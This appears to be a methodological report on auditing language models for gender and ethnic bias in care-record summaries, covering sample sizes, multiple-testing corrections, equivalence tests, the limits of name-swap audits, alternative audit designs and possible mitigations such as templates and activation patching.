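Ten runs per record require about 39% more summaries than one run, but only a seventh as many records. This is usually worthwhile because generating a summary takes seconds, while preparing a pair of records takes much longer. If preparing a pair takes as much work as generating and scoring ten summaries, about ten runs per record minimises the total work. If people rate every summary, fewer runs and more records may be better.

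Extra runs can reduce the number of records needed, but the evaluator would need 71 records even with unlimited runs, because the gap itself varies between records. An audit of 228 records with one run each could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.27 points or more.

The two standard deviations are assumptions, so an evaluator should estimate them in a pilot that isn't too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated one model's noise floor at 13.6% in their first test, on four cases, but at 8.7% in the later test, on 16 cases.

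### Allowing for many comparisons

An audit of four models with three scores and six summary lengths involves 72 tests. If none of the models treated women and men differently, an average of three or four tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Young and Matthews used it for 20 comparisons between models, which gave a threshold of 0.0025. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false positive, but it misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. With three p-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, while all three are significant under Holm's.

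When an audit tests thousands of individual words, even the Holm method is very strict. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not just the ones a user wants to report.

It also helps to limit the number of confirmatory tests. Before seeing any data, an evaluator could choose the gap in blind severity ratings as the main outcome, plan to apply Holm's method to a few secondary measures, and treat word counts as exploratory.

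### Testing whether a gap is small enough

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is fair. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as 0.1 points in either direction. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin, the data rule out a gap of 0.1 points or more at the 5% significance level. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

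These invented results use the standard deviations from the power example and ten runs per version:

| Records | Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 | Can't tell |
| 228 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.04 | Any gap is smaller than 0.1 |
| 875 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | There is a gap, but it is smaller than 0.1 |

The first two audits produced the same estimate, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the second is evidence of similar treatment. If the true gap is zero, an audit needs about 250 records, with ten runs each, to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within this margin.

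People who allocate support should set the margin by deciding how large a gap could change what someone receives. This is a judgement about care rather than statistics. There is no established margin for severity scores, and 0.1 is only an example.

Evaluators should also check that the audit can detect a gap when there is one. Steen and Markert did this by adding "Please put a particular focus on the women mentioned in the text" to one model's prompt. The model's score for bias in whom it mentioned rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

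To test whether the audit can detect a severity gap, an evaluator could soften a random tenth of the women's summaries by hand, enough to lower each one's score by about a point. This adds a gap of about 0.1 points to the average, which the audit should detect. To test for false positives, the evaluator could compare two batches of summaries of the same female versions, where the audit should find no gap.

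## What can a swap audit not show, and what can be used instead?

Even a well-designed swap audit tests only whether a model writes differently when you change the words that indicate someone's group. Some of the differences it finds may be medically justified, and it will miss any understatement already in the record.

### When a different output is justified

Women and men with the same symptoms don't always have the same illness, so a model that responds to gender isn't necessarily biased. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three models on a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the stated age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times, and the table shows how often it recommended emergency care.

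| Model | Women, 25 | Men, 25 | Women, 38 | Men, 38 | Women, 65 | Men, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% | 33% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure around the brain with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. The models tended to settle on IIH for young women and recommend an ordinary appointment. For young men, they more often suggested a tumour or other mass.

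The diagnosis can't fully explain the gap. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of its answers about 38-year-old women but still sent all of the women to emergency care. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers about 25-year-old women but sent none of them to emergency care. Giving the models the diagnosis and changing only the gender would show how much of the gap remains when the diagnosis is the same.

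A base rate (how common a condition is in a group) can justify a different recommendation, but only if it changes the expected harm of waiting. With two possible causes, that is

expected harm = P(IIH) × harm if IIH waits + P(mass) × harm if a mass waits

Suppose IIH is the cause in 90% of young women with these symptoms and 40% of young men, and a mass is the cause in the rest. If waiting does 2 units of harm with IIH and 10 with a mass, the expected harm is 2.8 for women and 6.8 for men, so it would make sense to send more men to emergency care. If waiting is equally harmful with either condition, the base rate makes no difference.

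Wong argues that both conditions need urgent investigation because IIH can permanently damage sight. But the study did not compare the models with clinicians, and Wong acknowledges that it can't show whether the women's or the men's rate was closer to correct. The study also used only one set of symptoms.

The models' average severity ratings were between 7 and 9 out of 10 for every version. An audit that compared only severity would probably have missed the gap, which is a good reason to score urgency separately.

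This defence is much weaker for summaries. Someone making a diagnosis has to estimate something unknown, and the patient's gender is evidence about it. A summary reports what the record already states. Mrs Ellis has lost 6 kg, and the share of women her age who lose weight doesn't affect whether that is true.

Base rates can still affect which facts are worth including. By the usual thresholds, a haemoglobin level of 125 grams per litre counts as anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so a good summary might mention it only for the man. And if a tool suggests a likely cause for Mrs Ellis's weight loss, it is making a diagnosis, and her gender may be relevant again.

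### Deciding which pairs should match

Evaluators can ask experts which differences would be appropriate. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues did this in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026) for answers that GPT-4o gave in July 2024. They wrote 84 pairs of questions, with the two versions in each pair differing in the patient's ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who was 30 in one version and 90 in the other.

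Three palliative care doctors judged whether the ideal answers to each pair should differ, how the actual answers differed, and whether they showed bias. In 91% of their judgements, the doctors said the ideal answers should not differ. All three agreed on this for 67 of the 84 pairs.

The kappa for this question was only 0.15, but that partly reflects how rarely the graders said "yes". If 91% of answers are "no", two graders who answered at random in those proportions would agree about 84% of the time. Still, the low kappa means the graders seldom agreed on which answers should be "yes".

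The graders disagreed more about bias. On average, a grader found it in 26% of pairs. A majority of graders found it in 15%, and at least one found it in 57%. In one pair, GPT-4o recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient, but only the answer about the Hispanic patient mentioned cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three graders called this biased.

For care summaries, experts should judge each pair of source records before they see any summaries, so that a model's output can't influence their view of which differences are proper. They could also name the specific facts that may differ, such as the haemoglobin result, and leave the rest of the record in the audit. The evaluator can report the gap with and without the pairs on which the experts disagree. These steps don't remove the experts' biases. A panel that believed older people need less pain relief would approve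 a summary that left out an older person's pain.

### What else a name signals

A swap that changes names also changes whatever else those names suggest. Researchers have long used names in correspondence audits, in which they send employers or landlords matched applications from fictitious people. In the best-known one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with names typical of white Americans got more calls from employers than matching ones with names typical of Black Americans. But the employers may also have been responding to something other than race that the names suggested.

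*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 US respondents in total. Respondents assumed that someone with a typically Black or Hispanic name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a typically white name. In one survey, the researchers also stated the person's education. The gap in perceived class between Black and white names remained, but was much smaller when the person had a degree from an elite university.

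People also infer age from names, which matters for records about older people. In Johfre (2020), *What Age Is in a Name?*, Americans guessed the age of people with 228 different first names. The average guess ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. They thought the Black-signalling names from the 2004 experiment belonged to younger people than the white-signalling ones. None of the 228 names suggested someone both old and Black, although Johfre had deliberately included names common among Black men born in the early twentieth century.

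In Belgium, *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* (Martiniello and Verhaeghe, 2022) surveyed 990 people of Belgian origin about 180 names. Respondents recognised Moroccan names as non-Belgian 99% of the time but identified them as Moroccan only 34% of the time. They also inferred religiosity, class and education from the names. Auditors who used such names could mistake a model's response to foreign-sounding names in general for bias against Moroccans.

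Choosing names that avoid signalling class can also weaken the signal of ethnicity. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to recognise names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers chose names like the first two more often, while less educated Black mothers more often chose names like the last two.

Defenders of name audits can reply that a class signal matters only if it affects the outcome. Butler and Homola tested this in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, using an audit with many names, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that status signals did not influence the people audited. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar point, that a language model can link a surname with an elite university without favouring that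 surname in a later decision.

An evaluator can test whether class explains the gap between names by giving both versions of a care record the same former job and type of housing, first with high-status details and then with low-status ones. If the gap stays the same, class is a less likely explanation.

### Names and other cues in language model audits

Language models make similar associations. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models what the names used in the audit suggested. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of social status varied with that race. The researchers therefore attribute any gap they find to everything a name signals, not to race alone.

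Audits of language models have also differed on who is at a disadvantage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites one audit in which Black women's names got the least favourable advice and another in which white women's names got the best hiring and salary recommendations. In the AgentFairBench hiring tests that showed a consistent effect, white men's names scored lowest, but the effect was small.

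Part of the disagreement may come from how each audit indicates the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary or legal advice. They indicated the user's race with a first name, an explicit statement, an earlier conversation or African American English. They then compared how each cue changed a model's answers.

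| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit statements for the same race | 0.84 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same race | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue thus affected the answers more than the race it indicated did. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of cues gave clearly opposite racial gaps, and the count for gender was also eight of nine. The direction of the gap from a single cue differed from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Names rarely differed from the majority for race and never did for gender, but the majority could be wrong.

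A model may also fail to infer a person's group from their name. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit statement, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. The models in this test saw only a first name and could answer "unknown", which may explain why they did much worse than those in AgentFairBench. If a name swap finds no gap, the evaluator should check whether the model identified the group from the name.

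A gender audit can avoid most of these problems by leaving names unchanged. For ethnicity, an evaluator could run one audit that changes the ethnicity stated in the record and another that changes the name, and report the results separately. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides tested names for studies in the United States. A British council would need to test names on local people, who may read them differently.

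### Can gender or race be changed on its own?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the reasoning behind swaps. The article, which is mainly about race in policing and prosecution, criticises the idea that discrimination is the effect of changing someone's race while everything else stays the same.

Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view that race is a product of history and social institutions, not a physical trait like freckles. Skin colour and names are only signs of it. Race also affects what other facts about a person mean, so two people of different races with identical credentials still differ in more than race. The article illustrates this for sex with a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts, which mean something different on each of them.

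Some facts in care records can also suggest different things about men and women. "He has not cooked since his wife died" may suggest an 84-year-old man who never learned to cook, while the same statement about a widow is more likely to suggest depression or dementia. A model that treated the woman's version as more serious might be reasoning sensibly.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination. Audits do so because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, which is a moral judgement that no experiment can supply.

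Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends swaps on the narrower grounds that an audit changes a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself. The audit sets the signal to what it would probably have been if the person's race were different, and checks whether the outcome changes.

Weinberger reuses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and others step off the pavement for them. Putting a cape on a commoner would show whether the cape changes how people treat the wearer on the pavement, but it wouldn't explain why Royals have power.

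A swap audit can find a fault in a model's summaries without settling what gender is. If a model leaves out a broken wrist when the record says "Mrs" but includes it when the record says "Mr", the model is at fault. However, the audit shows only that the model is sensitive to a label, and people still have to judge whether its response is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that researchers commonly treat the effect of perceived race as equivalent to discrimination.

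Weinberger also accepts that swaps work less well when many signals would have to change together. In 2017, actors re-enacted a US presidential debate with the candidates' genders reversed, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male version of Hillary Clinton more than they had disliked the original, partly because he smiled so much. That doesn't rule out gender bias, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A short care note is more like a résumé, where one signal can be changed on its own, while twenty years of case notes about marriage, work and family are more like the debate, because many signals would have to change at once.

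### Bias that was already in the record

A swap audit may find no gap even when women's summaries understate their needs more than men's do. Suppose Mrs Ellis and another client, Mr Shaw, both have needs that would score 8 out of 10. Her social worker played down her needs, so her record reads like a 6, while his reads like an 8. The model makes every need look one point milder, whatever the client's gender, so her summary reads like a 5 and his like a 7.

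| Person | Actual need | Record | Summary | Summary with gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Ellis | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mr Shaw | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Swapping gender changes neither summary, so the measured gap is zero. But Mrs Ellis's summary understates her need by 3 points, while Mr Shaw's understates his by only 1.

Steen and Markert judge a summary only against its source, so by their standard the model has treated her no worse than him. But a council also needs to know whether its summaries are safe to act on, and studies of clinicians' notes give reason to doubt that records describe every group's needs equally well. Akhras and colleagues acknowledge that their own test also can't detect bias from documentation practices.

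A model can also make an inherited difference larger without responding to gender. Suppose it often shortens "manages with difficulty" to "manages", and social workers use the longer phrase more often about women. The summaries would then understate women's needs more often than men's, but a swap audit would not detect this because both versions of each record contain the same phrase.

The gap between women's and men's summaries, when their actual needs are the same, is therefore

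total gap = inherited gap + content effect + label effect

The inherited gap comes from the records. The content effect arises when a model softens facts or phrases that are more common in one group's records. A swap audit measures only the label effect, which is the model's response to gender words themselves.

### Audits that need no swap

Other methods compare real records and include more of the total gap, but they need stronger assumptions.

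| Method | Parts of the gap it includes | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Swap audit | Label | The swap changes nothing else that matters |
| Retention in real texts | Content and label | The groups' texts are equally hard to summarise |
| Shifts in matched patients | Content and label | Matching covers every legitimate reason for a different shift |
| Independent assessment | All three | The assessment is equally accurate for each group |

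**Retention in real texts.** The evaluator counts how much relevant information summaries keep for each group. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, used 44 systematic reviews, articles that combine the results of many studies. Fourteen were about adults, 15 about children and 15 about older adults. Three models summarised the abstracts of the studies in each review, and the researchers checked which age terms from the review's published abstract appeared in the model's summary:

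retention = age terms in both texts ÷ age terms in the published abstract

| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

All three models kept the least age information for adults. However, the significance tests compared models within each age group, so they don't show whether the differences between age groups could be due to chance. The reviews also covered different medical topics and may describe age less distinctively when the participants are ordinary adults.

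Telling the models which age group the studies covered didn't reliably help. GPT's retention for adults fell to 62%. Qwen's rose to 93%, but Qwen also added more unsupported age terms.

For care summaries, the evaluator should count needs instead of age terms, because a summary can state that Mrs Ellis is 84 and still leave out her falls. This would apply the coverage measure described earlier to real records of women and men. If the women's records were longer or described more conditions, their summaries might keep a smaller share of needs for that reason alone.

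**Shifts in matched patients.** An evaluator can address some of this by pairing women and men whose age, diagnoses, apparent severity and record length are similar, then comparing how far each summary shifts from its source. The paired records still differ, so their scores don't cancel as they do in a swap audit, and people have to read and score the full records.

The record scores used to calculate shifts should come from different raters than the scores used for matching. Suppose women's records generally read as milder than men's. A woman's record that scores 8 is then more likely than a man's to have scored too high by chance. On a second reading, the matched women's records might average 7.6 and the men's 7.9. Calculating the shifts from the original 8s would make the women's summaries appear to lose an extra 0.3 points compared with the men's.

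Choosing what to match on is partly a moral decision. An evaluator who matches on diagnosis treats it as acceptable for a model to summarise some illnesses more vaguely than others, even if women have those illnesses more often. Matching on phrases such as "manages with difficulty" would remove the effect the evaluator wants to find. Kohler-Hausmann similarly argues that choosing statistical controls means deciding which reasons for unequal treatment are fair.

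Hiding gender can help separate the label effect from the content effect. Weinberger describes a study of traffic stops that compared the racial disparity by day with the disparity at night, when police were less likely to see a driver's race. The evaluator could similarly summarise each care record twice, once as written and once with gender-neutral words. If the gap between the matched groups shrinks, the gender words probably contributed to it. This assumes that the neutral wording doesn't affect one group's summaries for some other reason, such as awkward phrasing.

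**Independent assessment of need.** Detecting an inherited gap requires information from outside the record. An occupational therapist who hasn't read the record could visit each person and score how well they manage washing, dressing, walking and other everyday tasks. Raters would then score the same tasks from the summary alone, and the evaluator would compare their errors, measured against the therapist's scores, for women and men. For Mrs Ellis and Mr Shaw, the errors are −3 and −1, a gap of −2. Scoring their records as well would show that the whole gap came from the social workers.

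This is the most informative method and probably the most expensive. The visit must happen close to the date of the record, because someone's needs can change within weeks. The therapist will see whether the person is a man or a woman and may share the social worker's assumptions, so it helps to add measurements such as weight or a timed walk. The evaluator should also choose people at random from everyone with a record, because a sample of only those already referred for a visit could miss people whose needs looked too mild for a referral.

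## How widespread is the shift, and can it be reduced?

Rickman's clearest finding is about the first version of Gemma, a small model from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a swap audit of care summaries by the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether summaries staff read today still describe women and men differently. The closest evidence comes from older models and other tasks.

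### Newer models and other groups

In August 2025, Google said its teams would examine the study's findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI tools downplay women's health issues, study finds*, which reproduces part of a newspaper report. Gemma was by then in its third generation, which Google expected to perform better, and the company had never recommended it for medical use.

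A newer version may well do better, but nobody seems to have published the comparison. Age alone doesn't explain the original result. As LSE points out, Llama 3 is from the same generation as the Gemma model Rickman tested, and it showed no such gap. Anyone can download Gemma, and a downloaded copy doesn't improve when Google releases a new version, so a supplier could still be running the first version.

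*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) reports a null result for race. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 write discharge instructions for 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. Each model received each encounter four times, with the patient described as African American, Asian, Hispanic white or non-Hispanic white. The researchers then compared the texts' tone, subjectivity, readability, named entities (such as people and organisations) and most frequent words.

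Only one of the 28 main tests, the one for named entities in GPT-4's text, was significant (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly after correction. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 28 tests.

This makes a large racial difference in tone unlikely for these four models, but it provides little evidence about summaries. The models worked from a table that gave the patient's demographics, main diagnosis and HIV control, so they had almost nothing to leave out. The tests also did not account for four texts coming from each encounter. For the ten most frequent words, the chi-squared values were between 6 and 15, whereas independent texts with no group difference would average 27. The texts were much more alike than independent texts would be, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in wording. Hanna and colleagues warn that 100 encounters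 may be too few to detect subtle differences.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, cite a study in which language models simplified radiology reports and the versions for Black patients had a significantly lower reading grade level. Simpler text might help a patient or leave out something important, and a reading score can't show which.

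There is even less evidence about other groups. For age, Aghaebe and colleagues tested summaries of research abstracts, not care records. No published swap audit of care summaries appears to cover disability. Developers can use *HALF* to test newer models for gender bias, but the task is to summarize a news article in one sentence, so a good score wouldn't show how a model describes someone's needs.

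### Recent models on other tasks

Several 2026 audits tested more recent models on clinical decisions. The most relevant to severity is *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November by the EQUITRIAGE team. The team gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, short cases about patients in pain. They varied only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied through the patient's name.

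None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction. Equivalence tests also ruled out a difference of one point or more in rated pain on a scale from 0 to 10. On 50 cases written by clinicians, they ruled out a difference of a quarter of a point or more in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids were less precise. An earlier part of the study, with four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

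The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The models came from six families but were mostly small or older versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* examined 25,380 recommendations based on 705 dental X-rays. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed some recommendations when the prompt included the patient's race or sex. The differences remained statistically significant after correction but were tiny, with the largest less than 6% of the distance between two neighbouring answer categories.

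In September, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) reported a much bigger effect in *Beyond Accuracy*. They added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the original questions. They found that 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) had changed.

Much of this may have nothing to do with race or sex. The prefix adds text as well as a demographic group, and a model may change some answers when it is run again. When Yang and colleagues only paraphrased a sentence in similar questions, 14.1% of answers changed. Some of the new prefixes also didn't fit their questions. One came before a statistics question about a research study, and the default age of 45 could appear before a case about a newborn.

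Purkayastha and colleagues also used an LLM judge to look for stereotypes in the models' explanations. It flagged 3,128 pieces of evidence, but 1,932 of them fell into a catch-all "Other" category, and no clinician checked any of the flagged evidence.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026), another September study, covers ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Bolzoni and Capraro showed each model childlike sentences about things such as dolls and action figures, and asked it to imagine the writer. Two models went against the stereotype more often for masculine sentences, three for feminine ones, and five showed no significant difference.

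They also asked the models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 to 7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time, and Llama 4 Scout answered 1 every time. Asking one odd question 50 times shows how consistently a model answers that question, but not how it treats women and men in general. Still, the results are a good reason to test each model separately and look for gaps in both directions.

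### Why a biased decision does not establish a biased summary

A model may treat Mrs Ellis's gender as evidence when deciding how urgently she needs an assessment, but to summarise her care note it can copy "unable to wash or dress without help". So a model that rated her need as less urgent than Mr Ellis's could still write summary A for both.

A model that makes fair decisions may still write unfair summaries. Given the full note, it might rate both people's needs at 8 out of 10, then leave the weight loss out of only the woman's summary. Writing a summary involves many small choices about facts and words, which a single rating doesn't measure.

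The results from Purkayastha and colleagues also suggest that decisions and wording can differ. OpenBioLLM changed its answers most often, but GLM's explanations had the highest rate of stereotype flags.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes demographic biases in these models as "pervasive". Its examples include pictures of medical professionals and predicted death rates, neither of which is a good guide to what a model will leave out when summarizing a care record.

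The pain audit is more useful as evidence about LLM judges, because these models gave nearly the same severity score regardless of the patient's identity. But a quarter of a point is still more than twice the 0.1-point gap in the earlier sample size example, so an evaluator who wants to detect a gap that small needs to check the judge more precisely.

### Prompts and word choice

No published study appears to have measured whether any remedy reduces differences between groups in care summaries. Researchers have instead measured overall changes in framing, or group differences in other tasks.

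Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods for reducing framing changes, uneven coverage and hallucination. The table shows results for five of them, using Llama-3-8B on 1,000 Amazon reviews. "Framing changed" is the framing-change fraction described earlier. "Favours the start" is the share of summaries that resembled the first third of the review noticeably more than the middle third. Coverage is the summary's average similarity to all three parts.

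| Method | Framing changed | Favours the start | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% | 0.843 |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0.858 |
| Keep word choice equally unpredictable throughout | 13.8% | 15.5% | 0.902 |
| Summarise three parts separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0.910 |
| Warn the model about framing bias | 15.2% | 22.9% | 0.889 |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% | 0.891 |

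With the method that best reduced framing shifts, nine fewer summaries per 1,000 changed the framing label, a difference that could easily be chance. All five methods made summaries favour the start of the source text more often. If a care record runs from oldest to newest, such a summary could describe what someone needed years ago and neglect what they need now.

Making negative words less likely would be a particularly bad idea for care records, because suppressing words such as "unable" and "severe" could cause the understatement the method is meant to prevent.

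The warning told the model to "be mindful not to omit coverage of any portion of the text" and not to alter its sentiment. It is easy to add, and on news interviews it gave the best framing result for this model, but it only reduced the figure from 21.9% to 21.0%. A narrower instruction, such as to describe the person and not the text, might work better against the wording that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries. This would be easy to test with a swap audit.

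Horiuchi and colleagues tested whether prompting reduces differences between patient groups. They gave 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, varying the patient's race and sex, and asked the models for the diagnosis under three kinds of prompt. They made 96 comparisons between groups for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Significant differences | Expected by chance |
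|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 4.8 |
| Repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results | 4 | 4.8 |
| Think step by step | 0 | 4.8 |

The researchers suggest that step-by-step prompting may reduce bias, but they found 14 significant differences in 288 comparisons, almost exactly what chance would produce, and did not correct for the number of tests. The differences are split between prompts more unevenly than independent tests would usually give. However, the tests were not independent, because comparing four racial groups in pairs reuses the same answers, so false positives tend to cluster. A direct test would compare the size of the gap between groups under each prompt.

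Thinking step by step did not significantly change accuracy, so its main drawbacks are likely to be the extra time and computing it needs. Asking a model to rewrite a note in neutral language before using it is less promising, because this helped only a little in Huang and colleagues' experiment on stigmatising notes.

### Removing gender and restoring it afterwards

A service could hide the person's gender from the model. A program would replace "Mrs Ellis", "she" and "her" with neutral placeholders, the model would summarise the result, and the program would put the original words back. If this turns the female and male versions of a record into identical text, the model can't treat them differently. Any difference between the summaries would come from variation between runs or mistakes in restoring the words.

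This removes the label effect but would leave the inherited gap and the content effect. It also would not correct a model that understates everyone's needs equally.

Hiding a person's sex from the model would remove some clinical information. For example, without this information, a model can't determine whether a borderline haemoglobin result is worth mentioning. A program could reduce this problem by marking each result as low, normal or high before hiding the person's sex. Records of a hysterectomy or prostate operation are harder to handle, because keeping them reveals the person's sex and deleting them removes part of the medical history.

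Neutral words can also make a record ambiguous. If both Mrs Ellis and her daughter become "they", the model may mix up which of them fell and which visited. Numbered placeholders such as [PERSON 1] and [PERSON 2] would help, but a long record may mention dozens of people.

The program should leave age in the text, because it often matters to a patient's care. In one version of their triage test, Young and Matthews removed the name and gender but kept the age. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens without any information about race and sex.

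Ethnicity is much harder to hide. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that language models can work out a patient's race from clinical notes that don't state it. Language, religion, country of birth and family circumstances may all be clues, and some of them are essential for planning care.

### Templates with required fields

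A template can make it harder to leave out an important fact. Instead of asking for a short paragraph, the service asks the model to fill in a fixed set of fields. For Mrs Ellis, part of the result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Washing and dressing | Unable without help |
| Falls, with dates and injuries | Two in March; broke her wrist in the second |
| Weight change | Lost 6 kg since January |
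| Pain and its effects | Left hip; wakes her most nights |
| Tests and findings | X-ray showed severe arthritis |
| Help from family | Daughter visits every Sunday |
| Help from paid carers | Not recorded |

A summary with set fields has no place for an opening such as "The text describes", and a missing weight loss would leave a visible gap. Using the same fields for women and men should reduce differences in which topics their summaries mention. Staff can also check each entry against the record more easily than they can search a paragraph for omissions.

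Even with a template, a model could soften its summary by writing "needs some help" in the first field. Telling it to copy numbers, dates and statements about what someone can't do would help. A swap audit should then compare the entries field by field, since a model might fill in every field for both people but give more detail about the man.

The main drawback is that the summary loses any information the template has no field for. Mrs Ellis might be frightened of falling again, or might refuse to use a walking frame because of how it looks, and neither fits neatly into the fields above. A free-text field for other important information would help, but the model would again have to choose what to put in it.

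A model can also invent something to fill an empty field, so "not recorded" should be an acceptable answer. Staff need to know that this doesn't mean "no", since Mrs Ellis might have a paid carer even if her record never mentions one.

These are predictions based on how templates work, not measured effects. An evaluator could test them by running the same swap audit on free-text and template summaries, then comparing the gaps between groups and the number of unsupported statements.

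### Changing a model's internal activations

Developers could also try to change how a model represents gender internally. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Ahsan and colleagues searched OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for the activations that represent a patient's gender and race.

They used a method called activation patching:

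1. They gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved its activations for the word "Male" at one layer.
2. They asked the model to describe a typical patient with a particular disease.
3. While the model processed the name of the disease, they replaced its activations at that layer with the saved ones.
4. They checked whether the patient in the finished description was now a man.

Before the change, 98% of the patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in the model's text were women. After the researchers at least doubled the strength of the inserted activations, all of them were men. The text remained about as fluent. Race was harder to change because the relevant activations were spread across more of the model.

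The researchers then used the method to study bias in decisions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries about women with anxiety, replaced the gendered words with "patient", and set the gender by changing the model's activations. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the gender was set to female. In a similar test of race, it judged Black patients to be at risk 8.25 points more often than white patients.

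Ahsan and colleagues did not try to reduce either difference, and mention mitigation only as possible future work. A developer might try to reduce a gap in summaries by suppressing the model's representation of gender as it writes. That could lose the same clinical information as removing gender words from the record, but the loss would be harder to notice because the record would still look complete.

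The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a council couldn't use it on a commercial model available only through an online service. Results from one small model may not apply to others, and developers would have to recheck the effect after each update.

### NHS England's test

NHS England's data science team has built a tool that could help with such testing. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates fictional patients and their hospital notes. The team released notes for 50 adults and 20 children, with about 20 to 50 notes per patient covering a hospital stay.

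The software first generates a patient's basic details, using a simulator that reflects the UK population. It then picks a reason for admission from a table the team compiled by hand. GPT-4o writes the details of the admission, a timeline of events and a note for each event. Other steps check the notes against the timeline and add abbreviations, typing errors and different writing styles.

The project includes a notebook (a document of runnable code) that tests for gender bias using Rickman's approach. A language model changes the patient's gender throughout the notes, and LLM judges look for differences between the discharge summaries of the male and female versions. Poulett and colleagues don't report any results from it.

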